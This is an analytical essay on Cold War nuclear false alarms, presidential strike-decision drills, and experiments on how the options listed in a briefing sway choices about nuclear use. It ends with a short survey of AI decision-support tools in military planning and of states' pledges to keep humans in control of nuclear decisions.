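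The same fault recurred on 6 June, and a software patch failed to catch it. Bomber crews started their engines again, but NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers handled this alarm without convening a threat conference. The command centers had kept a telephone line open to one another since 3 June, which probably helped.

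Brown called the situation "very serious" but trusted what he called human safeguards. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured, and thought officers might have been jumpier if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* makes a similar argument about errors that happen to combine. In these cases the safeguard was a disagreement between the computers and the sensors. Officers would have had less evidence to judge by if the sensors themselves had been wrong.

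### The night call to Brzezinski

In the best-known story about these alarms, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked him to confirm this and make sure the Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. Odom called back to say there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, since he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before he meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

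Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff, published the story in a 1996 memoir and said Brzezinski had told it to him. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the call to 9 November 1979. Inter Press Service gives the same date, but Kimball (2019), in a nearly identical passage, dates it to 3 June 1980.

The documents fit the June alarm better than the November one. The June alarm came early in the morning, and Odom wrote afterward that he had monitored the Pentagon's conference call "last night" and found it "eerie". The Strategic Air Command's display showed 200 missiles and then 2,020, close to the 250 and 2,200 in the story. The November display reportedly showed 1,400. However, Gates blamed exercise tapes, the cause the press gave for the November alarm. Brzezinski or Gates may have combined the two alarms.

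No released memo confirms that the call took place. Brown's reports on the two alarms do not mention it, and neither does *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski's note answering Carter's questions about the June alarm. An aide could have phoned Brzezinski without going through the formal conference, so these omissions do not disprove the story. But the story comes from Brzezinski's memory, as Gates retold it about sixteen years later.

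If the story is true, Brzezinski, the senior civilian who heard about the alarm, was more inclined to launch than the officers handling it. Gates wrote that he was "convinced we had to hit back". The officers could see that the sensors showed nothing, while Brzezinski knew only how many missiles had been reported and had a few minutes to respond.

### What Carter practiced

The National Security Council's *NSC Annual Report* (1977) describes the White House's emergency procedures at the start of Carter's term as "neglected, rusty, and out of date". That year the Pentagon began telephone drills, code-named Ivory Item, to practice the Missile Attack Conference, the emergency call that would include the president. According to the National Security Archive, officials canceled one rehearsal because they could not get all the commanders onto a secure line. Brzezinski missed another because a duty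 officer had not called the White House switchboard.

Carter joined the drill on 6 October 1977. Planners chose a scenario in which the Soviet Union attacked with land-based missiles only, because it would "give time for dialogue". Charles Duncan, the deputy secretary of defense, told Carter afterward that there would be 17 minutes' warning of such an attack.

The war plan had three responses to a surprise attack. The first was a "minimum" version of Major Attack Option 1, which spared the Soviet government to allow negotiations and tried to limit deaths and economic damage. The second was the full version of the same option. The third remains secret, but the Archive's editors think it was another attack with the forces on alert. They estimate that the two known options would have used hundreds of warheads and possibly well over a thousand. Smaller "selected" attacks were available only if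 a crisis had been building.

Planners used a computer program called COBRA to estimate the deaths from each option, including those from six months of fallout. They also wrote in their briefing papers that the minimum option had two "major disadvantages", which censors have deleted. The editors read this as a sign that planners preferred the larger attack. If Carter saw the same text, he received the smallest known option together with advice against it.

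Carter complained about the number of people on the line. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, recently recalled that there were more than 20, and that Carter asked how he could take advice from people he didn't know. Odom wrote in his rough notes from 1977 that everybody's assistant was listening, which supports Aaron's recollection.

Nobody outside the government knows what Carter chose. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs told participants to destroy any tapes and transcripts. The Archive's editors think Carter probably ordered retaliation, but cannot tell whether he did so before or after the simulated warheads landed. The exercise therefore gives no evidence on whether the procedure pushes presidents to launch early.

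President Carter's walk-through of the nuclear strike procedures led to changes in the decision handbook. He wanted "a more succinct checklist", and the Pentagon began simplifying how it presented the three response options. The National Security Council staff wrote that officers had spent years guessing what a president would need "without a single clue from a President!" Some Pentagon officials were surprised to learn that Nixon's 1974 order required regular contact between planners and the president. Carter wrote in his diary that no earlier president had walked through the procedures, although Nixon had joined a test exercise on his airborne command post in 1969. As far as the records show, Carter asked for a clearer presentation of the options but did not question the targets.

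Later drills were harder. Brown proposed scenarios with submarine missiles and with the loss of warning sensors. General Robert Rosenberg, a former National Security Council staff member, remembered one in which the team playing the Soviet Union destroyed American command centers and "the exercise ground to a halt".

### Reagan and Ivy League 82

President Reagan took part in a simulated missile attack conference at the Pentagon on 17 November 1981, but no decision he made that day is public. A much larger exercise, Ivy League 82, followed on 1–5 March 1982. Thomas Reed, a national security aide, thought Reagan needed a full briefing on the war plan first, and William Clark, the new national security adviser, arranged one for 26 February. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* combines Reed's memoir with documents about both events.

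The briefing outline listed three options for immediate use: major attacks, a launch under attack, and the withholding of strikes on certain countries or cities. Reagan would probably have misunderstood at least the option to withhold strikes. Franklin Miller, the Defense Department official who later helped revise the plan, wrote that planners had defined "city" so that an attack sparing cities would have destroyed them anyway. The Archive also reports that planners regarded launching on warning as a military matter, so Reagan had no real control over the second option until later in the decade. Limited options required preparing more forces beforehand.

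William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president in the Ivy League exercise in place of Reagan, and Richard Helms, a former CIA director, played the vice president. Reed recalled that on 1 March Reagan watched a preview of the simulated attack in the White House Situation Room, in which much of the United States "turned into a sea of red". On 5 March Reagan phoned the players from his ranch and told them he prayed that nobody would ever have to use the procedures.

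The official scenario is still secret. According to a Wall Street Journal report from that month, the simulated Soviet forces used chemical weapons and struck an American ship with a nuclear weapon, and Rogers ordered small nuclear strikes in reply to the chemical attack. On the fourth day a massive Soviet attack killed him in the White House, and Helms then ordered the SIOP. Because warheads had already hit Washington, his order was not a launch on warning.

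Reagan received information and watched other people decide. Reed thought he "absorbed the discussions well", but Reagan's diary entry for 1 March does not mention the exercise. CIA officials who reviewed the exercise found that unfiltered intelligence reports had "inundated" the player-president. In a related drill, Richard Schweiker, the health secretary and a possible presidential successor, had trouble understanding the SIOP briefing, although he had served on armed services committees in Congress.

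### Butler's testimony

General Butler commanded US strategic forces at the end of the Cold War. In a 1998 book by the journalist Jonathan Schell, quoted in *Mad Fiction* (Blair 2014), he said that national policy assumed the United States could absorb a first wave of attacks before retaliating, but that "at the operational level it was never accepted". Instead, he said, planners created a process that would "drive the president invariably" toward launching while the attack was still on its way.

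Blair agreed, because a few Soviet weapons could have killed the American leadership or cut it off from its forces, and because planners had made early launch essential to destroying the most important Soviet targets. A president who wanted to wait would have had to give up much of the plan, which Blair thought would take far more will than approving an attack.

The best independent support for Butler's account comes from Odom, who wrote *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* while still in the White House, a few days after the June 1980 alarms. He compared the SIOP to the German and Russian war plans of 1914, which leaders could not reverse once they had begun. He wanted forces that could survive a large attack and answer it when the president chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". The Archive's editors add that the Strategic Air Command had already adopted launch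 on warning as its usual method and trained missile crews for it. Miller's criticisms also fit Butler's account, but they are not fully independent because they appeared in Butler's own memoir.

Other evidence limits the claim. Brown assured Carter in June 1980 that the United States would not take "any offensive action based on false information". Blair himself corrected the idea that nobody could stop the SIOP once it was under way. Commanders held codes for an order to end further launches at a set time. He also thought Soviet submarines off the coast could have destroyed Washington before anyone had told the president. In that case, pressure on the president would not have mattered, because a general with authority delegated in advance might have tried to send the launch order.

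"Invariably" is too strong for a decision that no president has faced. Butler knew how the plan worked and what his officers expected, so he is a good witness to how they designed the process, but he could only predict how a president would respond.

### How vulnerable forces make waiting look like failure

The way planners measure success can make a process favor early launch without anyone recommending it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a country has 1,000 warheads in silos and 1,000 on submarines at sea. Each warhead has its own target and an 80 percent chance of destroying it. An incoming attack would destroy 90 percent of the warheads in silos.

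| Decision | Warheads left to use | Expected targets destroyed | Share of planned damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch before the attack arrives | 2,000 | 1,600 | 100% |
| Wait, if orders are certain to get through afterward | 1,100 | 880 | 55% |
| Wait, if orders have a 50% chance of getting through | 1,100 | 440 | 28% |

If the plan requires 1,600 destroyed targets, only the first choice succeeds. A briefer could report these figures honestly, and the president would still hear that waiting achieved about half of the goal or less. During Carter's presidency, Pentagon officials worried about the bottom row, fearing that weaknesses in command and control could make retaliation "virtually impossible", according to the National Security Archive.

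The result depends heavily on the goal of retaliation. If the goal were to be able to destroy 300 targets, waiting would meet it easily as long as orders got through. Some of the extra damage from launching early might matter little, since many warheads would hit empty silos. Sturdier communications or a smaller damage goal would therefore remove much of the pressure to launch early, even if the silos stayed as vulnerable.

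The table also leaves out the chance that the alarm is false. Let *q* be that chance, *V* the value of the extra damage from launching early, and *C* the harm from attacking a country that has not attacked. Launching early is better only if (1 − *q*)*V* is greater than *qC*. With a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, *V* would have to be more than one-ninth of *C*. That condition is very hard to meet, since *C* would include the war that followed. A damage forecast gives the president part of *V* but neither *q* nor *C*. However, the formula leaves out deterrence. Visible readiness to launch in time might discourage an attack.

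### Officers and presidents who held back

The officers who handled the alarms had a sense of *q* and acted on it. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that under the rules the Pentagon duty officer should have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered doing so but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom, who was on the call, found it "chilling" to wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

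He told Brzezinski that the White House could have put him and Carter on the line instantly, but with only uncertain data "on which no confident decision could have been made". Reaching Carter sooner would have given him more time to decide but no better evidence.

Real missiles also set off an alarm on 14 March 1980, when Soviet launches from the Kurile Islands produced a range of possible tracks that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that the conference ended after five minutes, when officers determined that both missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. An earlier alarm, on 21 June 1978, took seven minutes to trace to a computer error. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) explained that an attack was unlikely from the start, because the radar involved was one of the last in the warning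 sequence and nothing else had detected one.

These cases count against the idea that the warning system pushed everyone toward launch. But they all happened in peacetime, when officers had good reason to expect an error, and no president heard the options in any of them. The bias Butler described would begin only after officers had decided an attack was probably real.

Presidents have also turned down nuclear options when they had more time. Kennedy did not use SIOP-62 or Kaysen's smaller alternative over Berlin, and Nixon used neither of the nuclear options in the 1969 report on North Vietnam. Both had weeks to consider other courses and did not stand to lose their nuclear forces by waiting. Their restraint shows that a prepared option need not lead to an attack, but it is weak evidence of what a president would do with seven minutes to decide. Reagan might have held back even with so little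 time. According to the National Security Archive, his top advisers wondered before he took office whether he would order retaliation at all if he learned that Soviet missiles were coming.

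## Experiments on choosing from a list of nuclear options

Carter's choice in the 1977 drill and anything Reagan decided in 1981 are still secret, so researchers have had to study how other people choose from a list of nuclear strikes. They have put participants in the president's role or asked members of the public what they would prefer. Some studies also changed the list to see whether this affected the choice. One change was to add an explicit no-launch option. Another was to give people a list with two strike options instead of one, and the evidence on that change is much more detailed.

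### The Nuclear Biscuit

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute built a virtual reality simulation of a president's decision under attack. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card a president uses to authenticate an order. Borger's Guardian article *'15 minutes to save the world'* (2021) describes going through the simulation.

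Borger was sitting at the president's desk when a siren sounded and a military aide led him to an underground situation room. A voice in his headset told him that Russia had launched 299 missiles, most likely at American missile silos, and that an estimated two million Americans would die, while a Secret Service officer talked to him about evacuation. A general then pointed out a countdown clock that showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds. The general said the United States would lose all its land-based missiles if Borger had not decided by the time the clock reached zero.

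The aide laid out three sheets of paper with a strike on each:

- a limited attack on Russian missile silos and major submarine and bomber bases, which would kill 5 to 15 million people
- a full-scale attack on Russia's nuclear forces, which would kill 10 to 25 million
- an attack that also struck war industries and the Russian leadership, which would kill 30 to 45 million

None of the sheets offered the option to wait. Borger rejected all three and ordered an attack on Russia's remaining weapons only after the first missiles had landed and officers had confirmed that the attack was real. Participants could therefore invent their own option, but Borger found the pressure to choose from the list "almost overwhelming". An aide asked how he would face the country if he failed to respond.

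Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants so far had selected one of the three strikes on the list and that "only very few decided not to respond". Weiner said that participants wished they knew more but felt they had to decide anyway, and she thought some picked an option just to get the experience over with.

Weiner and Kütt collected their data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. The program hosted the project and expected results in 2024. In April 2025, Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of the sessions and the interviews that followed in an academic archive under the title *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), and delayed their release until December. The archive's entry lists no publication based on the transcripts.

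Two-thirds of participants chose to launch, even with warnings that the alarm might be false, according to Riles in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the notes to a podcast interview with Weiner. This is the only overall figure, and Riles gives no sample size. It is also unclear whether the figure includes people who tried the simulation at demonstrations, such as the more than 30 senior congressional staff members counted in IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*.

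Two-thirds is lower than Kütt's remark suggests. He spoke while the sessions were still going on, and the remaining third may include people who, like Borger, decided to retaliate later.

In a seminar summary for Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt wrote that their results cast doubt on how rationally any president would decide under attack. But a high launch rate is weak evidence of irrationality, since someone who thinks carefully about deterrence might also launch. The launch rate also doesn't show how much the list of options contributed, because the siren, the clock, the general's warning and the aide's question all pushed participants toward launching and would have done so with a different list. To measure the list's effect, a researcher would have to change the list and keep everything else the same.

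### Adding a no-launch option

Weiner later used a survey to test whether telling people they could decline to launch would change their choices. She suspected that advisers might not mention this option and that a president under stress might not think of it. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025) reports that more people declined when Weiner told them directly that they could than when she gave them only strikes with different death tolls. The additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have chosen the strike with the lowest casualties.

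In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente describe the same pattern, in which "many people" choose not to launch when that option is explicit and most choose some form of retaliation when it is absent. They list an unpublished manuscript by Weiner, Slovic, Kütt and two colleagues on how sets of choices affect decisions in a nuclear crisis, and it is probably the full report of this experiment. Neither account gives percentages or the number of respondents, so the effect could be small or very large.

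Weiner's explanation is that people who wanted to refuse "didn't have the presence of mind" to ask for something that was not on the list. Her finding about who switched fits this well, since the smallest strike is the closest thing to a refusal on a menu of only strikes. But the finding could also be an artifact of the survey format, because people who take surveys expect to pick one of the listed answers, and some may have assumed that refusing was against the rules. A president who knew that no rule required a launch would not make that mistake. The Biscuit somewhat supports Weiner's explanation, because participants there could ask for something else, yet most still took a sheet from the desk.

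Weiner wants any real briefing to include a no-launch option "with equal visual and audio support", and says there is no harm in requiring it. Someone who believes prompt retaliation is essential might object that listing this option would make restraint look like a recommendation. But listing a strike makes it look recommended too, and a president already has the authority to refuse every strike on the list. The extra entry would take up very little of the decision window.

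The wording of the "do not launch" entry would matter more, because it could mean never retaliating or only waiting for the attack to be confirmed. Borger would have wanted to wait. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente suggest listing "pause and verify" as well as "do not launch". A president who thought the alarm might be false could then wait without giving up the option to retaliate.

### Fourteen surveys about a war with Iran

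The evidence is far more detailed on what happens when a second strike option is added to the list. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,957 American adults, conducted in September and October 2024, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans. Paul Slovic is a psychologist at the University of Oregon who studies how people judge risk. His co-author Daniel Post is a Navy commander who used to train the Strategic Command officers who advise on nuclear strikes.

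The experiments built on a 2017 survey by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, which asked respondents to choose between continuing a ground war against Iran, which would kill 20,000 American troops, and ending it with an air strike on an Iranian city. According to Scientific American, about 56 percent approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about 48 percent approved of one that would kill two million. About 59 percent said they would support a president who ordered either. The survey also offered a conventional strike that would kill 100,000 people. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that Americans were willing to kill Iranian civilians to spare American troops with either kind of weapon.

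Slovic's team gave respondents a mock news story in which Iranian jets have sunk an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 sailors. American troops have invaded Iran and will eventually win, but their advance has slowed. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs has given the president a report on a "shock strategy" of using one large nuclear weapon against Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city. The report does not recommend a course of action.

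Respondents then said whether they would rather continue the ground war or launch the strike. The researchers varied the number of troops who would die in the ground war and the number of civilians the strike would kill. The percentages in the table come from the response counts in the supplement to *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*. Each is based on about 200 people, so differences of a few percentage points between cells mean little.

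| American troops expected to die in the ground war | Prefer a strike killing 100,000 civilians | Prefer a strike killing 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|
| No number given | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 21% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 25% |
| 8,000 | 36% | 32% |
| 20,000 | 46% | 36% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 36% |

Support rose steeply with the number of American lives at stake but depended much less on how many Iranians would die. When 100 or 1,000 troops were at risk, respondents found killing two million civilians about as acceptable as killing 100,000. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to "psychic numbing", a weakening of the emotional response to deaths as their number grows. Support for the two strikes differed clearly only when 20,000 or more troops were at risk, perhaps because respondents had begun to compare the losses on each side. One respondent wrote that 40,000 was a large share of 100,000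 "but tiny compared with 2 million".

Respondents in the top row took the survey about five weeks after everyone else, and the story they read mentioned political opposition to the war instead of giving a number of deaths. These differences may partly explain the low support.

In two further surveys, the strike would reduce American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000. It would save 8,000 troops, the same number as in the surveys where 8,000 were at risk and a strike would save them all. People were less willing to use the weapon when some troops would die anyway, and the researchers put the probability that this difference was real at about 98 percent. A briefer could describe the same number of saved lives either way, and the wording might change the answer.

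Personal attitudes mattered as much as the size of the stakes. The researchers asked eight questions on subjects such as the death penalty, abortion, gun control and belief in hell, and counted the answers they regarded as punitive. In the surveys with the smaller strike, 47 percent of people who gave five or more such answers preferred the strike, compared with 10 percent of those who gave none or one. Forty-four percent of Republicans supported it, compared with 21 percent of Democrats, but the difference disappeared among the most punitive members of each party. The label "punitive" is debatable, because one question was about Confederate monuments and another about gun rights, and the researchers concede that the items overlap with authoritarianism and party loyalty.

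Women were more willing than men to launch in all ten surveys in which a strike would prevent all of a stated number of expected troop deaths. Men were more willing when the scenario included no number. But women who supported a strike were more likely than men to support it only slightly, so some of them might have changed their minds in a longer discussion.

### What a second strike did to the choice

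Later in the same survey, respondents learned that the military had suggested a revised plan with two possible targets in the city. A strike on one would kill 100,000 civilians, and a strike on the other would kill two million. Respondents then chose again, this time among the ground war and the two strikes.

Everyone faced the same three options the second time, but Group A had first considered the 100,000-death strike and Group B the two-million-death strike. The table leaves out the two surveys in which some troops would die anyway.

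| Preference | Group A, first choice | Group A, second choice | Group B, first choice | Group B, second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground war | 68.4% | 67.8% | 72.4% | 60.0% |
| Strike killing 100,000 | 31.6% | 28.2% | Not offered | 34.9% |
| Strike killing 2 million | Not offered | 4.0% | 27.6% | 5.1% |
| Either strike | 31.6% | 32.2% | 27.6% | 40.0% |

Slovic's team had predicted that support for the 100,000-death strike would rise once a much deadlier one appeared beside it. In Group A, support instead fell from 31.6 to 28.2 percent. The change was larger in Group B, where the researchers added the smaller strike to a list that already contained the larger one. Support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose from 27.6 to 40.0 percent in that group.

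Kissinger's committee warned that smaller strikes might be more tempting in a crisis. In Group B, offering the smaller strike made nuclear use more likely but greatly reduced the expected number of civilian deaths. Of the 888 people who had preferred the ground war, 169 switched to the smaller strike, and another 259 people switched to it from the larger strike. If a person picked at random from Group B had been president, the expected number of civilians killed by a nuclear strike would have been about 550,000 with the first menu (27.6 percent of two million) and about 140,000 with the second.

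The calculation leaves out deaths in the ground war and anything that might follow a nuclear strike. In the scenario, Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Against an enemy that could escalate, as the Soviet Union could, a higher chance of using nuclear weapons might easily outweigh the lower death toll of the strike.

### Why this was not a decoy effect

In the decoy effect, an option becomes more appealing when a clearly worse one is placed beside it. Scientific American illustrates it with cinema popcorn at $4 for a small, $7.50 for a medium and $8 for a large. Few people want the medium, but it makes the large look like a bargain at only 50 cents more.

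In the Iran surveys the two-million-death strike could have served as the decoy. It offered the same benefit as the smaller strike, an end to the war with no more American deaths, and killed twenty times as many civilians. Only Group A can show whether it worked, because only Group A had judged the smaller strike before the larger one arrived. The counts in the supplement to *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* make it possible to follow what happened:

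1. At first 839 people preferred the ground war and 388 preferred the 100,000-death strike.
2. After the larger strike appeared, 39 of the 839 moved to the smaller strike, as the decoy effect predicts. That was 4.6 percent of them.
3. Of the 388 who had already chosen the smaller strike, 45 moved up to the larger one and 36 went back to the ground war.
4. The smaller strike therefore gained 39 supporters and lost 81, which left it with 346.

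A decoy has to look worse to everyone, but the 45 people who moved up to the larger strike evidently did not see it that way. About three-quarters of them were in the most punitive category, and some wrote that they wanted to punish Iran. The 36 who went back to the ground war seem to have had the opposite reaction. One explained that seeing the two death tolls had led to "careful consideration" and a wish that as few civilians as possible die on either side.

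Group B's 12-point rise had a different cause. The option the researchers added was better than the existing strike, so it could not have been a decoy. Slovic and colleagues call the result "comparative evaluation", meaning that people found the smaller strike acceptable because they judged it against something worse.

Accounts for wider audiences have blurred this distinction. Before the study appeared, *Scientific American* described the result as a decoy effect. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* (Post, Slovic and McDermott, 2026) also called it a decoy effect and reported that 37.4 percent of respondents had changed their preference. That figure applies only to Group B, and more than half of those who changed moved from the larger strike to the smaller one. In Group A, about 10 percent changed their preference.

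Even comparative evaluation may not explain all of Group B's rise. A person who refuses to kill two million civilians to save 20,000 soldiers but would kill 100,000 to save them is not necessarily biased, because the first question offered that person no acceptable strike. Group A's first answers suggest how many such people there were. When offered only the smaller strike, 31.6 percent of Group A preferred it, 4 points more than the share of Group B that preferred the larger strike. So roughly 4 of the 12 points could reflect a consistent preference for a less deadly attack.

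The groups' second answers suggest that the remaining 8 points or so came from the option each group had considered first. The researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, and by the second answer both groups had the same menu. Yet 40.0 percent of Group B wanted a nuclear strike, compared with 32.2 percent of Group A. This difference of nearly 8 points has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

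This could have happened in at least two ways. Starting with two million deaths may have made 100,000 seem modest to Group B. Or people in Group A who had already refused the 100,000-death strike may have refused it again to be consistent, while Group B had never been asked about it. The wording may have added to the difference. The military's "revised bombing plan" would have looked to Group B like an improvement that spared 1.9 million people, whereas for Group A it added a target where far more people would die.

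The study cannot separate these explanations because the question with three options always came second. A group that saw all three options at the start would have shown how a menu affects people who have not yet committed to an answer, whose position is closer to that of a president opening the decision handbook.

### How people explained their choices

After the second choice, respondents wrote a short explanation and rated how important several considerations had been to them. Of the 169 people in Group B who moved from the ground war to the smaller strike, 82 percent said it was moderately or very important that killing 100,000 people was "somehow better" than killing two million. One of them hated thinking this way but called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". About half of the 169 also rated the feeling that nuclear weapons should never be used as important, even though they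 had just chosen to use one.

Slovic and colleagues found that people who considered the comparison important supported the smaller strike more often than people who did not. The gap averaged 46 percentage points across groups of the same sex and similar punitiveness. It is weaker evidence that comparison drives the choice than its size suggests, because participants rated the comparison's importance after choosing. Anyone who has just picked the smaller of two strikes has a reason to say that the difference between them was important.

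The written explanations are more informative. In *To 'use or not to use' nuclear weapons*, Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues (2025) identified ten themes in 2,422 of them, using a statistical method that finds groups of words people tend to use together. They then matched each person to the theme that fitted best. The table gives the six largest themes.

| Main theme of the explanation | People | Ground war | Strike killing 100,000 | Strike killing 2 million |
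|---|---|---|---|---|
| One nuclear attack invites others | 553 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Killing innocent people is wrong | 550 | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| American lives are worth more | 332 | 6% | 84% | 10% |
| The choice is difficult and all options are bad | 244 | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Humanitarian rights and ethics | 207 | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| It is time for payback | 198 | 18% | 55% | 27% |

People who refused to launch mostly relied on a principle or on consequences the survey had not mentioned, such as other countries using nuclear weapons later. Those who chose the smaller strike more often compared the numbers given. Many who found the choice difficult complained that the options were limited, yet 70 percent of them picked the smaller strike. They resembled the participants in the Nuclear Biscuit who felt that something was missing but still took a sheet from the desk.

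These explanations come from the same respondents as the 2026 study, so they do not independently confirm it. They may also be partly rationalization. The researchers' model used people's ratings of the "better bomb" comparison as one of its inputs, so any link it found between those ratings and the themes is partly a product of the method. The link between the themes and the choices is stronger evidence, because the choices were not an input.

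Participants in the Biscuit gave reasons that hardly appear in the Iran surveys. Weiner told Borger about their uncertainty and the pressure to decide, and Riles reports from the interview with her that they fell back on protecting military assets ahead of human survival. The reasons probably differed because the two briefings emphasized different losses. The Biscuit's general warned of losing the land-based missiles, whereas the news story about Iran had a headline about American troops. In both studies, people tended to worry about the loss that the briefing put first. Support for a strike was also lowest in the Iran surveys that gave no number of troop deaths. Whoever writes a briefing may therefore influence the decision through the losses it names as well as the options it lists.

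### From survey respondents to presidents

Post, Slovic and McDermott argue that presidents, advisers and military leaders are subject to the same biases as everyone else, despite their expertise. Post's experience at Strategic Command makes this somewhat more credible, but their evidence from military people is about emotions. In a military sample, 89 percent said they would feel high levels of anger after a significant escalation by an enemy, and 29 percent said the same of fear. Post, Slovic and McDermott also cite research in which anger made people more willing to take risks. Neither finding shows that officers would respond to a menu of nuclear options as the online respondents did.

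Presidents would probably choose differently from survey respondents, because they would be responsible for the result and could question the estimates. Respondents in the Iran surveys had to accept that one bomb would end the war and save every remaining soldier, which a sensible president would doubt. Several presidents have turned down nuclear options when they had time to think. But a president might also be more vulnerable than a respondent in some ways, being tired, frightened or angry, and surrounded by officers who expect an order.

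The Iran surveys are hard to apply to a missile attack because they had no time limit, and participants could have continued the ground war and still used nuclear weapons later. The Biscuit had a time limit, but its participants were deciding whether to retaliate against Russia, while those in the surveys were deciding whether to use nuclear weapons first in a war they were winning. Comparing the two-thirds who launched in the Biscuit with the 40 percent in Group B is therefore no way to measure the effect of time pressure.

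The Iran surveys apply better to slower decisions, such as Kennedy's over Berlin or Nixon's over North Vietnam. In NTI's *Risky Business*, Post proposes requiring a president to consult a wide range of advisers before any nuclear use that is not urgent. If missiles were on the way, there would be no time for that consultation, and the quality of the prepared list would matter more.

### What a menu omits and what it places side by side

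A list of options could lead a president to choose the smallest strike in two ways. If the list leaves out the choice not to launch, a president who wants to refuse may take the smallest strike as a substitute. The president may also come to see that strike as acceptable because the others on the list are worse. Weiner's survey is evidence of the first effect, and Group B is evidence of the second. The Biscuit's menu had both features, since it offered no option to wait and listed its smallest attack, which would kill at least 5 million people, beside one that would kill at least 30 million.

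A single experiment could measure the effects of listing an explicit no-launch option and of listing the largest strike. Four groups would face the same attack and the same time limit. One would see both options, one would see neither, and the other two would each see a different one of the two. If adding the no-launch option reduced launches equally with and without the largest strike, the effects would be independent. If the reduction were smaller when the largest strike was listed, the presence of a frightening alternative would be making restraint less appealing.

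The remedies also differ. An explicit no-launch option is easy to add, but the Iran surveys suggest it has limits. Respondents were offered the ground war both times, and up to half still preferred a nuclear strike. Post, Slovic and McDermott recommend presenting nuclear options alongside conventional ones and the option of not responding at all. That would correct an omission but would not stop people from comparing one strike with another.

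Comparison is harder to prevent because people can compare strikes whenever a menu has two. Removing the larger strike would take away a choice a president might want, and removing the smaller one would bring back the problem Nixon complained about. The order of presentation is easier to change. People who considered the two-million-death strike first were ultimately more willing to use a nuclear weapon than people who began with the smaller strike, even though both groups finished with the same options. If that result holds for fresh respondents under time pressure, an officer who begins the briefing with the largest attack may get a different decision from one who begins with the smallest.

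## Evidence on AI systems that propose military options

Human planners or researchers wrote all the options in the war plans and experiments described so far. By late 2026, armed forces were using AI, mainly to find targets in conventional wars, and developers were building systems to draft whole plans. No public evidence shows that a government has given its leader a list of nuclear responses that AI wrote or ranked, so researchers' knowledge of that task comes from simulations.

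### Four tasks at different stages

"AI decision support" covers at least four tasks: sorting warning data, nominating targets, drafting courses of action (plans for what forces would do and when), and ranking those plans for a decision-maker. The table shows how far each had progressed by late 2026.

| Task | Conventional war | Nuclear decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting sensor and warning data | Deployed, for example in Ukraine's Delta system | Little public detail |
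| Nominating targets | Deployed, for example in the US Maven Smart System and Israel's Gospel and Lavender | No public evidence of use |
| Drafting courses of action | Mostly in development | No public evidence of use |
| Ranking courses of action for a leader | Tested in research | Tested in research simulations only |

The examples of deployed systems come from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which adds that most military decision-support systems are still in research and development. It also lists nuclear command and control among the areas where armed forces are developing or fielding AI, but does not say what the software does there. Nuclear command and control includes communications, warning and planning, so the listing alone is not evidence that AI helps to choose nuclear targets. Missile warning also used automation long before modern AI. The computers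 behind the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 prepared warning data for officers.

Most current work on AI that drafts military plans uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that developers were already working on applications to help senior officials plan for scenarios and develop courses of action. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a design for a system that drafts courses of action automatically. A published design is weak evidence that any commander uses such a system, though armed forces might not announce that they use one.

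### What governments say about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to leave any decision about nuclear use to people, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions itself.

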